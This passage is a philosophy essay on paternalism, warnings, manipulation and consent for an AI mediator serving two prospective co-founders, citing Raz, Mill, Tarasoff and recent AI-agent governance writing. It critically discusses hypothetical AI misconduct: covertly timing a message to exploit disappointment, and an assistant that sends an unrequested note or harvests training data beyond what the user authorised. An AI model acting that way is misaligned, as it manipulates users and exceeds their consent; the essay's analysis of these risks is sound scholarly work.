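John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of leaving adults to run their own lives. It contains several arguments, and full knowledge affects them differently. One is that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or not fit the case. This argument doesn't work against a mediator with full knowledge, because by assumption it knows Ana's circumstances better than she does.

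Mill also argues that choosing exercises a person's faculties. Someone who lets others plan her life needs only the ability to imitate, while someone who plans it herself has to observe, reason, decide and keep to her decision. This argument holds up better, but a clever mediator could account for it by calculating how much practice Ana needs and leaving her the decisions that would teach her most, as a parent lets a child struggle with a puzzle. She would then be practising on decisions the mediator selected for her.

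Mill's remaining argument is that a person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is her own, even if it isn't the best in itself. This is harder to answer, because no fact about how the partnership would turn out can refute it. But Mill doesn't show how much it matters that a choice is one's own. Few people would give that much weight in choosing between two brands of printer, and some would give it less than Mill does even in choosing a career.

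### Matters better decided by oneself

Raz builds the same value into his theory through his independence condition, which restricts authority to matters where it is better to follow reason than to decide for oneself. Kirby traces this condition to Raz's view that autonomous people are part creators of their own moral world, because they partly determine what is valuable for them by taking on projects and relationships. If Ana would come to care about the company because she had chosen it, some of her reasons for founding it do not exist until she chooses, so the mediator cannot weigh them beforehand.

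*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide, but the condition may fail for a member to whom the decision matters as an exercise of her autonomy. Whether to start a company with Ben is closer to the second member's case. *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) mentions romantic choices as cases where acting on one's own judgement can matter more than being right.

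Placani also identifies a weakness in the condition. It requires people to compare the value of acting correctly with the value of deciding for themselves, and the two may have no common scale. Ana might agree that the mediator would improve her prospects by a third but be unable to tell whether that outweighs losing the decision. So the condition protects her most clearly in extreme cases and gives less guidance in between.

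Stephen Darwall argues that the service conception fails before this condition applies. In his example, which McBride (2011) recounts in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, a saver would provide better for his retirement if he followed a financial expert's orders. The case seems to satisfy the normal justification thesis, yet the expert gains no right to the saver's obedience, and the saver does her no wrong if he ignores her. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall calls better compliance with reasons a reason "of the wrong kind" for authority. By analogy, a prize for believing that it will rain would give someone a reason to want the belief, but it would not be evidence of rain.

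In his main reply, Raz agrees that the expert has no authority over what the saver does and says she has authority only over what he should believe. Once she has named the best fund and he believes her, he knows as much about that choice as she does, so he no longer does better by obeying her than by acting on his own belief. Raz also denies that satisfying the thesis is always sufficient for authority.

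On this reply, if the mediator can tell Ana its conclusion and she has good grounds to believe it, a recommendation gives her everything the service conception could justify, and she has no further duty to obey. Raz's exceptions include coordination problems, such as which side of the road to drive on, where the directive itself helps create the reason to follow it. The recommendations in the founders' game of Chicken are similar, since Ana has reason to yield partly because the mediator is coordinating her move with Ben's. But whether to go into business with Ben is mostly not a coordination problem.

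### Finding the one who knows

An authority also has to be recognisable. Viehoff argues that obeying an expert compensates for a person's own unreliability, so it doesn't help someone who finds it no easier to identify the expert than to make the original decision. Suppose Ana would choose correctly 60% of the time on her own, and the best system would do so 95% of the time. If the other systems are always wrong, obeying the one she picks improves her odds only if she has more than a 63% chance of picking the best one. If the others are right 40% of the time, a chance of about 36% is enough. Viehoff's claim that she must be more reliable at finding the expert than at deciding the matter is therefore too strict in some cases. But a more accurate system wouldn't remove the need to identify it, since even if the best system were always right, she would need more than a 60% chance of picking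 it in the first case.

Full knowledge of Ana and the other participants does little to help her here, because it doesn't give her a way to check the system or its owner's interests.

Raz accepts that "to exist authorities must be knowable". Kirby asks whether the subject must also believe that the authority is legitimate, finds support for both answers in Raz's writings, and concludes that Raz has to choose between them. If belief is required, a person who follows the authority is still exercising her own judgement, but a sceptic has no duty to follow it, however accurate it is. If belief is not required, the authority can have authority over someone who thinks it is a fraud, and Raz can no longer say that she remains self-reliant.

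A mediator between two people needs both of them to have reason to follow it. Viehoff similarly argues that an expert who claims to govern a community needs authority over most of its members, but different members may have reason to follow different experts. Ben might have good evidence for trusting another system and none for trusting Ana's. Ana's system would then lack authority over Ben, even if it had authority over her.

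### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund argues that knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give someone authority over them. In a 2006 exchange in Cato Unbound, he calls assuming that it does the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right gave people a right to rule, Catholics could rule everyone else as long as Catholicism were true. If they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was. Estlund thinks expertise justifies authority only when the claim to expertise is acceptable to a wide range of people, including many who are mistaken, as long as their views are neither crazy nor vicious. He doesn't deny that there can be legitimate bosses, but in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) he says that "because I know best" doesn't make anyone a boss, including the Pope and Estlund's own mother.

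The economist Bryan Caplan, his opponent in the exchange, replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that the test of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the test fails to block every form of rule by experts, and Viehoff reports doubts about whether anyone can draw a principled line between the views that count and those that don't.

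A mediator with full knowledge could pass the test as a forecaster without passing it as a judge of how Ana should live. If it had correctly predicted the fate of thousands of companies, reasonable people of almost any outlook would accept its forecast for Ana's company. But reasonable people disagree about how much independence is worth compared with security, and no record of correct predictions could settle that question.

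Unlike the governments Estlund discusses, Ana's assistant is a private service that she signed up for, so its right to act comes from her authority to sign up, not from its knowledge. Viehoff distinguishes two ways in which expertise can matter. It might create a duty to obey, or it might be a good reason to give someone a position whose authority has another source. A solicitor's learning is a reason to hire her, but she acts for a client because the client has instructed her. Similarly, a mediator with full knowledge would be the best candidate for the job, but someone would still have to appoint it.

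Viehoff describes another kind of limited authority. When a passenger has a heart attack on a plane, a doctor who cannot perform the resuscitation can direct someone else step by step. The helper ought to do as he says, because she already has a duty to try to save the passenger and following his orders is the best way to do it. The doctor need not be an expert on whether she has that duty. Similarly, if Ana has decided to found the company, she may have good reason to follow the mediator's instructions on registering it, in the order it gives them. Those instructions are conditional on an aim she has chosen.

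### Can one informed adviser rank every life?

One problem with the full-information argument is that it assumes a single informed Ana with a consistent set of wishes. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable because some facts about a life can be learned only by living it, so the informed Ana would have to experience each life open to her. If she lived them in sequence, the earlier lives would change how she experienced the later ones. After twenty years of running a company, she could not find out what it is like to start one without knowing what is coming. If she instead forgot each life before beginning the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would have judgments made from incompatible points of view and no neutral one from which to choose between them.

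Connie Rosati raises two objections in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which Norlin reviews. She argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Full information might change Ana so much that the actual Ana would have no reason to accept her informed self's opinion. Rosati also argues that what people notice and appreciate in a life depends on their character. The boldness that lets someone enjoy running a company may prevent her from appreciating a quiet job, so no single character would let a person know what every life is like to live.

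*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* shows that the problem can arise with only two lives. In one example, if a woman marries, she adopts such high ideals of marriage that she would prefer to be single, but if she stays single, her standards are lower and she would prefer to be married. In another, she would prefer whichever life she had. Suppose Ana is like the woman in the second example. She would come to prize independence if she became a founder and security if she became an employee. A mediator with full knowledge could predict both reactions and still not know which life was better for her. Her later gratitude would not show that it had chosen well, since she would have been equally grateful for the other choice.

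Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information accounts against Rosati by counting personal ideals among a person's motivations. Ana's informed self would then represent the person she hopes to become as well as the person she is. This makes the adviser less of a stranger to her, but it leaves open what to do if her ideals conflict.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, distinguishes four versions of Railton's view and defends one. In the version he defends, the informed self can want Ana to want something only if wanting it would not be irrational for her and she could rationally come to want it. That limits the informed self to wishes it could justify to her with information it could reliably convey. This version is more plausible, but it no longer supports deciding for Ana silently, because an adviser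 limited in this way is very close to one that has to recommend and give reasons.

One could also accept that no perfect ranking exists but deny that this matters much, because people compare some lives easily. A life in which the company goes bankrupt within a year and Ana loses her savings is worse than either of the others from nearly any point of view. This reply seems right. The mediator can often identify choices that would be disastrous for Ana, but it may still have no fact to rely on when it ranks two lives that would both go well.

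### Soft and hard paternalism

Interference seems most attractive when a choice could end in disaster. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of interference. Soft paternalism permits interfering with a dangerous choice only if the choice isn't voluntary enough, for instance because the person is misinformed, drunk or under pressure, or if a short delay is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism also permits overriding a competent adult's voluntary, informed choice.

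Mill's example of soft paternalism is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the bystander should warn him and let him decide. In Ana's case, a soft paternalist mediator might delay the company's registration for a day and ask whether she has looked into Ben's finances. If she then learned about the debts, thought it over and still wanted to go ahead, only a hard paternalist would stop her.

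Full knowledge greatly strengthens the case for soft paternalism. A human bystander has to guess what someone knows and how clearly they are thinking, and often interferes with a person who understood the risk. A mediator with full knowledge could tell that Ana believed Ben was solvent and that this belief mattered to her decision. It could intervene only when she was missing something important.

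Full knowledge does much less to justify hard paternalism than soft paternalism. A paternalist with full knowledge would not be wrong about the consequences, but might still lack the standing to decide for someone else, and would still face the difficulty of ranking lives.

Soft and hard paternalism can merge, however, if "informed" comes to mean "as well informed as the mediator". Ana could never meet that standard, so the mediator could treat all her choices as defective and block any of them in the name of soft paternalism. Feinberg avoids this by requiring only that a choice be voluntary enough, and he sets a higher standard when the risk is greater and the harm harder to reverse. Ana can order lunch without knowing much about it, but she needs to know more to invest her savings. Soft interference should also end once she has the missing fact. If the mediator keeps the fact from her to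 protect Ben, and blocks the registration month after month, the effect on her is the same as hard paternalism. The conflict between her need for a warning and his privacy therefore has to be settled separately.

### Is recommending always milder than acting?

Most of the objections so far still allow the mediator to recommend, which seems a modest power because Ana can always say no. Suppose it has three ways to propose the partnership and can predict how many people like Ana would accept each. The figures are invented.

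| Wording | What Ana receives | People like her who accept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A note that Ben's skills complement hers, with the failure rate for new companies | 20% |
| Practical | The same note with a suggested first step, coffee on Thursday | 55% |
| Timed | A message on the evening after she misses a promotion, hinting that Ben may soon find another partner | 90% |

Ana is free to refuse either message. But at least 70 of every 100 people like her would accept the timed message and refuse the plain one, so for them the wording determines the answer. A mediator will send the timed message if its goal is for the company to exist, and the plain one otherwise. A mediator with full knowledge would know how Ana herself would answer each message. If her answers differed, it could choose the outcome by choosing the message and still record the decision as hers.

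A recommendation can interfere more than an action when its effects are harder to reverse and its influence is harder to notice. If the mediator booked the coffee without asking, Ana would know that the idea wasn't hers, and she could quickly cancel. The timed message could lead her to resign from her job, believing that she had thought of it herself.

The percentages alone don't show that any of the wordings is wrong. If 90% of people accepted a message because it was the clearest, sending it would be good communication. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion gives the person reasons to consider, and coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative, which she will certainly notice. Manipulation leaves her options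 in place but influences how she chooses between them. The timed wording fits this definition if the mediator picked it because disappointment and fear of losing out would weaken her judgement, and she doesn't know that's why.

Some critics doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. A relative may openly use guilt to get a visit, and it may still work. If the critics are right, telling Ana about the timing would not always make the message acceptable. But hidden influence is the more serious danger with a mediator that knows her well, because she has no opportunity to resist it.

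Karen Yeung's *'Hypernudge'* (2017) explains why data-driven systems are particularly good at this. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives, such as a canteen putting fruit at eye level. Yeung's hypernudge changes continually for each person. The system observes how someone responds, combines this with what it has learned from everyone else, and rearranges what that person is shown next. The canteen's customers can all see where the fruit is and complain to one another about it, but only Ana sees her message, and she doesn't see the two that the mediator decided not to send.

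Thaler and Sunstein reply in *Nudge* (2008) that some framing is unavoidable. The canteen has to put the food in some order, and the mediator has to use some words. Even saying nothing has a predictable effect, since Ana and Ben might then never speak. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that whoever arranges a choice should aim to make people better off by their own judgement, and that organisations should not use a nudge they would be unwilling to defend in public.

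They are right that the mediator cannot avoid having an influence. But instead of choosing a wording by how many people will accept it, the mediator could choose the one that leaves people best able to state the terms and risks, and fix that rule before it knows which answer it would prefer. Ana could then read the rule and object to it. The timed message would fail this test. It would probably fail the publicity test too, because few companies would want to announce that they time messages for when customers are having a bad day.

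The standard "as judged by themselves" helps less than it seems to, for the same reason that Ana's later gratitude did. If she would be equally content as a founder or an employee, she would later endorse whichever wording the mediator had used. The mediator could not solve this by asking her in all three ways and acting only on a consistent answer, because at most 20 of every 100 people like her would accept every time and at most 10 would refuse every time. The other 70 or more would change their answer with the wording, so a forecast that they would agree if asked depends on who writes the question.

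## When should the system warn, and whom?

A warning seems to avoid the problem with persuasive wording, because it gives a person a fact and leaves the choice to her. If the mediator tells Ana that many new companies fail, she can still found one. But a warning is useful only if it tells her something she doesn't know, and when the danger comes from another person, the mediator often knows about it because that person confided it. The mediator can recommend a plan or cancel a meeting without explaining why, but it cannot warn Ana about Ben's debts without revealing something about them, and it cannot undo that disclosure.

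How much a warning exposes, and whom, depends on who receives it.

| Who receives the warning | Example | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person making the choice | The mediator tells Ana that her savings would last five months | She may not want to know |
| Another participant | It tells Ana about Ben's debts | Ben told it in confidence |
| An outsider | It tells Ben's sister that he has written about suicide, or tells the police that he has threatened someone | The outsider may act on a mistake before Ben can correct it |

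### The duty to warn

The best-known ruling on when a confidant must disclose what they were told is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help have Poddar committed. Officers detained him, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that no one take further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

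That is her parents' account, which the court took as its starting point because it was deciding only whether they could have a case. It held that they could. A therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or who should have determined it by professional standards, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, this can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

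People normally have no legal duty to warn others about what a third person might do. The court made an exception because of the therapist's relationship with Poddar, even though Tarasoff was never a patient. The campus police also knew about the threat, but that knowledge alone did not create a duty to warn her, and they had no special relationship with Tarasoff or Poddar.

The court also said that a therapist should disclose a confidence only if necessary to avert danger to others, and should do so discreetly, preserving as much of the patient's privacy as possible while still averting the danger.

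Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He wrote that holding therapists liable for violence they ought to have predicted would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". California later moved in his direction. Under the rule in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1134* (2012), a therapist is liable for failing to warn and protect only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

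Other states' rules differ widely. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) cites a count in which 33 states impose a duty to warn or protect, 11 jurisdictions permit a warning without requiring one, and six give no guidance. Most states with a duty require an identifiable victim and an imminent threat, but commentators have taken "imminent" to mean anything from a few days to several months. Therapists seldom lose in court, and *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found only six verdicts for plaintiffs in 70 appellate cases from 1985 to 2006.

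### Would people stop confiding?

Justice Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, predicted that a duty to warn would increase violence. He thought some dangerous people would avoid treatment, others would hide their violent thoughts from their therapists, and a warning would destroy the trust that treatment depends on. He added that far more patients make threats than carry them out, so the duty would harm many patients who would never have hurt anyone.

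Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested this prediction using differences in which laws states adopted and when. He found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 5%. This supports Clark, but the effect is surprisingly large, because a rule about therapists could change a state's total homicides that much only if it affected the treatment of many potential killers. The result held up under Edwards's alternative models and falsification tests, but the explanation that patients were avoiding treatment is an inference from the change in homicides after the laws.

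Johnson and colleagues recommend that therapists tell the patient before giving a warning, where possible. They cite research in which therapists who had discussed the warning with the patient beforehand reported that it helped their relationship or had no effect on it, while those who had not discussed it reported harm. Telling the patient first also gives the therapist a chance to find out whether the threat was sincere.

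A mediator with full knowledge would know about a danger even if nobody confided it, but existing systems mostly depend on what people tell them. If users think a chatbot may report them, those with the most to hide can stop confiding in it, and the chatbot then loses the warning signs and the chance to talk them out of doing harm.

### The right not to know

Some people would rather not be warned about a danger they face. Huntington's disease is incurable, and as Lucassen and Gilbar (2018) explain in *Alerting relatives about heritable risks*, each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Some people at risk would rather live with that uncertainty than learn that they will become ill. The right not to know is a patient's right not to have doctors tell them such things against their wishes.

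Opponents of a right not to know argue that it undermines the autonomy it is meant to protect, because someone who refuses important information about her life leaves part of it to chance. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, answer by distinguishing the decision whether to receive information from later decisions that would use it. A woman who knows her family history can make a well-informed decision not to be tested, even though her later decisions about work or children will be less informed as a result. But Davies and Savulescu don't think every refusal deserves the same respect, since a patient who has heard only that "something has come up" in his results doesn't know what he is refusing.

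They also reconsider Mill's unsafe bridge. In their interpretation, a bystander may stop the traveller because it is safe to assume he cares more about staying out of the river than about being left alone. Doctors cannot always make the equivalent assumption about a patient. A woman might want children, know that a diagnosis would stop her from having them, and prefer not to find out. Doctors also usually have more time than the bystander, since a patient can hear the news next month.

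A real mediator, lacking full knowledge, would have to ask Ana what she would prefer, but Davies and Savulescu point out that asking can reveal that there is bad news. A traveller who is asked whether he wants to know about the safety of a bridge would infer that something is wrong with it. The mediator can avoid this by asking every new user, before it has found anything, which kinds of bad news they want to hear, such as news about health or money.

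Defenders of the right not to know disagree about people who never said whether they want to be warned. Some base the right on autonomy and hold that a person must claim it explicitly. Others base it on privacy and think that anyone who volunteers upsetting news must justify doing so, even if the recipient never objected. The second view seems better for untreatable illness, where a warning may achieve little. But when Ana can still avoid the loss, as with money she is about to invest, her silence is weak evidence that she wants to remain ignorant.

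The right not to know can also conflict with someone else's wish for secrecy. *Professional duties are now considered legal duties of care within genomic medicine* describes an English case in which a man who had killed his wife learned in psychiatric custody that he had Huntington's disease. He forbade his doctors to tell his pregnant daughter, fearing that she would end the pregnancy. She later sued, saying that she would have ended it, but lost in 2020, partly because the judge was not convinced that she would have.

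The judge nevertheless recognised a new legal duty. According to the HKU Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust and others*, the hospital trust had to balance the daughter's interest in knowing her genetic risk against her father's interest in confidentiality and the public's interest in medical confidentiality generally, and then act on the outcome. The duty did not automatically require the trust to tell her. Her claim to the information was unusually strong because her father's diagnosis was also information about her own body.

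### What should Ana hear about Ben's debts?

*Tarasoff* would not require the mediator to tell Ana about the debts, because Ben hasn't threatened anyone. The English balancing test is a better model, although it comes from a case about serious illness. Under that test, the mediator would weigh the risk to Ana's savings and several years of her work against Ben's privacy and the interest of everyone else who wants to confide in it. Ana's interest becomes urgent only when she is about to commit herself, so while she is still wondering whether to approach Ben, the mediator has no good reason to mention his finances.

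Waiting also means that asking Ben for permission to tell Ana no longer reveals her interest in him, because he already knows of it by the time they are negotiating. The mediator can go to him first, tell him that Ana needs this information before she signs, and let him explain it to her himself.

Suppose he refuses. The mediator could suggest that Ana ask about his finances, but how much this reveals depends on who else receives the same suggestion. Say that a fifth of prospective founders have debts their partners don't know about:

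- If only the partners of indebted founders receive the suggestion, Ana can be certain that Ben has debts.
- If a quarter of the other partners also receive it, the chance that Ben has debts is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50%.
- If everyone receives it, the chance remains 20%, and Ana has learned nothing about Ben in particular.

A suggestion that everyone receives protects Ben completely, but it is easy to ignore. Under a firmer rule, the mediator would not register any company until the founders had exchanged statements of what they owe, or each had chosen to go without the other's. Ben could then disclose his debts, withdraw, or ask Ana to proceed without his statement. She could agree if she preferred not to know, and her choice would be reasonably well informed because she would know what kind of information she was declining.

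The hardest case is one in which Ben gives Ana a false statement. The milder measures have then failed, and if the mediator proceeds, it helps him deceive her. A direct warning seems justified, but it can be short. The mediator can tell Ana that Ben's statement is incomplete and that she should not sign until she has confirmed his debts independently. That is enough for her to protect herself, so she doesn't need the names of his creditors, his reason for borrowing or the letters in which the mediator found out.

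### One correct alert in 106

So far the mediator has been right about Ben. But a system that screens all its users for dangerous people would often be wrong, even if it were very accurate by ordinary standards.

Suppose one user in 10,000 is dangerous. A detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of dangerous users, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 99% of harmless users alone. Among a million users:

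| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are correct, or about one in 106. The detector rarely flags any given harmless person, but there are so many harmless people that false alerts greatly outnumber correct ones. For half its alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.99%.

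In *Tarasoff*, the American Psychiatric Association and other professional societies raised a version of this objection, arguing that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority replied that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. But therapists know their patients and consider a warning only when a patient has alarmed them. If one in 100 of those patients is dangerous, and therapists judge as accurately as the detector, about half of their warnings would be correct. The court's reply is therefore much more persuasive for therapists than for a company that scans everyone.

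Human review can raise the share of alerts that are correct. If reviewers are as accurate as the detector and their errors are independent of its errors, they will confirm about 90 of the 95 correct alerts and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half the remaining alerts will be correct. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because reviewers read the same messages as the detector, and a violent short story may mislead both.

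The acceptable error rate also depends on who receives the warning. If one alert in 106 is correct, and every correct alert prevents the harm, warning does more good than harm only when the harm prevented is more than 105 times as bad as a false alarm. When a life is at stake, that might easily be true if a false alarm leads to an awkward phone call from a friend, but it might not be true if a false alarm sends armed police to a distressed teenager.

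A mediator with full knowledge would flag the 100 dangerous users and nobody else, so the only objection to letting it warn people would be confidentiality. A real system would also flag some people wrongly, and anyone who wants to let it warn must justify the harm to them. Someone can therefore consistently accept warnings from the ideal mediator and reject them from any system now in use.

### Notifying families, friends and the police

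OpenAI has separate arrangements for alerting parents, friends and the police about ChatGPT users. Its parental controls let parents receive alerts when a linked teenager's account shows signs of acute distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes alerts about adult users, which OpenAI began introducing in May 2026. An adult user can nominate one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then assess the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, but includes no chat details or transcripts.

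This is close to the minimal warning for Ana. The user chooses the recipient in advance, hears about the possible warning first and can remove the recipient at any time. Because of these protections, the system does nothing for people who never nominate anyone, and they may include some of the most isolated users.

Users give no such consent to being reported to the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 without referring her to the police. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) added that OpenAI had identified the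 account for "furtherance of violent activities", considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to the Canadian government. The letter said that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had banned the account but warned nobody outside the company. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, so the ban had not kept her off ChatGPT.

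Critics concerned with safety thought OpenAI had done far too little. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reported. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* called on the company to disclose what it had known in June and whether it was concealing similar cases. Edelson is a law firm suing OpenAI over the suicide of a 16-year-old user, so it is not a neutral observer. It also reports that OpenAI defended its high threshold for referring users to police by arguing that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

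O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria. These criteria depart from the duty to warn in most American states, which requires an identifiable victim and an imminent threat.

The privacy objection to the change is that looser criteria also flag more harmless people. Suppose the looser criteria raised sensitivity in the earlier example from 95% to 99% and lowered specificity from 99% to 97%. Before any human review, the detector would find four more dangerous users per million and flag 19,998 more harmless ones. Reviewers would then read more private conversations, and some of their mistakes would send police to someone's home. Clark's worry about treatment applies here too, since a troubled user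 who fears a referral may stop talking to their only confidant.

No one knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. In Berkeley, the psychologist did tell the police about Poddar, and they spoke to him and let him go.

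## What counts as consent to being advised or represented?

OpenAI can report a user to the police without the user's consent because others may be in danger. Most of what a mediator could do for Ana and Ben doesn't prevent such danger, so the mediator needs Ana's consent to read her messages or write letters in her name.

Consent permits an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd wrote that it can turn a trespass into a dinner party. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) describes giving consent as exercising a normative power, because the person changes what others may do by deciding that they may do it. Consent can also make an act less wrong without making it permissible. Someone who thinks boxing is wrong can still think a punch is less wrong if the other boxer agreed to the fight.

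Advice usually needs little consent. A friend may tell Ana, without being asked, that she would make a good founder. When a mediator advises her, she mainly needs to consent to the data use behind the advice, such as reading her messages and recording how she responds. Representation needs more consent because the mediator uses a power that belongs to her and changes her standing with other people.

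### When a yes is valid

Consent is usually thought to be valid only if the person is competent, understands what she is agreeing to, agrees voluntarily, and can withdraw it later. It also has a limited scope. An AI agent that chooses its own steps and adapts to its user makes all of these conditions harder to meet.

Competence is the easiest condition to meet. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* reports studies in which ordinary people accepted consent as valid if the person was capable of deciding autonomously, even if she did not make the decision rationally or authentically. But competence can lapse, and while a solicitor who sees that a client is drunk or newly bereaved can postpone the signing, an agent that takes typed instructions at any hour may not notice. A mediator with full knowledge would notice, and could either wait until the person's judgment recovered or deliberately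 make its requests while it was impaired.

Disclosure is harder. A surgeon can describe an operation beforehand because she knows roughly what she will do. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the user of an AI agent specifies the end and the system chooses the means, so there may be no list of steps to show Ana when she gives her instruction. The supplier can give her a list of everything the agent is able to do, but it is too long to help her much.

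Even a full disclosure is no use to Ana if she misunderstands it. The usual worry is that misunderstanding makes her decision less autonomous, but Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief does this. If he is right, Ana's decision to use the assistant could be fully her own even when she thinks it only drafts letters. But she still hasn't agreed to let it send them, so her understanding matters at least to what her consent covers. Her understanding can also go out of date, since an assistant that learns from her and receives updates may behave differently in June than it did in March.

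Dependence can make consent involuntary, as threats and hidden influence can. Rida mentions services that people can in practice reach only through an assistant. An adaptive assistant can also create dependence gradually. After two years, Ana's assistant has information about her contacts, habits and unfinished plans, so when it requests access to her bank account, refusing and moving to a rival would be much harder for her than in the first week.

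Finally, Ana must be able to withdraw her consent. *Delegation Rights (2026)* includes this in its definition of a user's right to let a machine operate her account, because delegation she can't withdraw starts to resemble giving the account away. Withdrawal doesn't always take effect at once. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes agents whose credentials keep working for hours after someone revokes the permission behind them. Withdrawing consent also can't take back a letter that Ben has already read.

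A right to withdraw at any moment can also leave users worse off. In the three-move game described earlier, Ana and Ben both did better on average under a plan that neither could abandon after hearing their instructions. A fair compromise would let Ana leave before any new round but hold her to a round that had already begun, as long as she knew this when she joined.

### From a named act to "whatever is best"

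The scope of Ana's consent could be anything from a single errand to control of her career.

| What Ana agrees to | Example | What the mediator decides | When it oversteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named act | "Send Ben this message at noon" | Almost nothing | It changes the text, recipient or time |
| A type of act | "Arrange coffee with colleagues I might work well with" | Which colleague, and when | It proposes a company instead of coffee |
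| A goal | "Find me a business partner" | The means | It uses means she would not have expected |
| Whatever it judges best | "Manage my career" | The goals as well | Almost never, going by her words alone |

People mostly give agents goals, and agreeing to a goal is not agreeing to every means of reaching it. A client who asks an estate agent to sell her house has not agreed to let the agent threaten a reluctant buyer. A workable rule is that consent to a goal covers the means Ana would expect and would be entitled to use herself, and that the mediator must ask about anything else. The drawback is that a very capable mediator is valuable partly because it thinks of means she would not expect, and it would have to ask before using them.

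Consent to whatever the mediator judges best corresponds to what *Overlaying Governance (2026)* calls full delegation, in which an agent speaks for a person without constraints. Ana could grant this knowingly, but her consent would cover a letter resigning from her job as much as a letter to Ben, so the mediator would have to predict each time whether she would approve. In practice, this is predicted consent after a single act of real consent at the start, and her main protection is being able to cancel the delegation.

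Software permissions often don't match any row of the table. According to *Overlaying Governance*, designers find it hard to constrain everything an agent might do and easier to limit which resources it can reach. So an assistant asks for access to a mailbox or a calendar, while the person granting that access has a particular purpose in mind.

Suppose Ana lets her assistant read and send email and see her calendar so that it can schedule a dinner with old friends. It finds a draft note to Ben about starting a company, sees that she is free on Thursday, finishes the note and sends it. The assistant had technical permission for every step, but Ana had agreed only to let it schedule the dinner. *Delegation Rights* therefore limits an agent both to what the user's account allows and to what the user has authorised. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure (2026)* treats exceeding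 the authorised scope as a wrong against the user, for instance when an agent uses her access to collect training data for the company that made it.

Permissions can also combine to allow something nobody agreed to. ITPro gives the example of a business whose agent is allowed to read customer records and to write to a marketing platform. Someone authorised each permission separately, but when the agent moves a customer's data from the records to the platform, it uses the data in a way the customer never accepted.

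### Why not ask every time?

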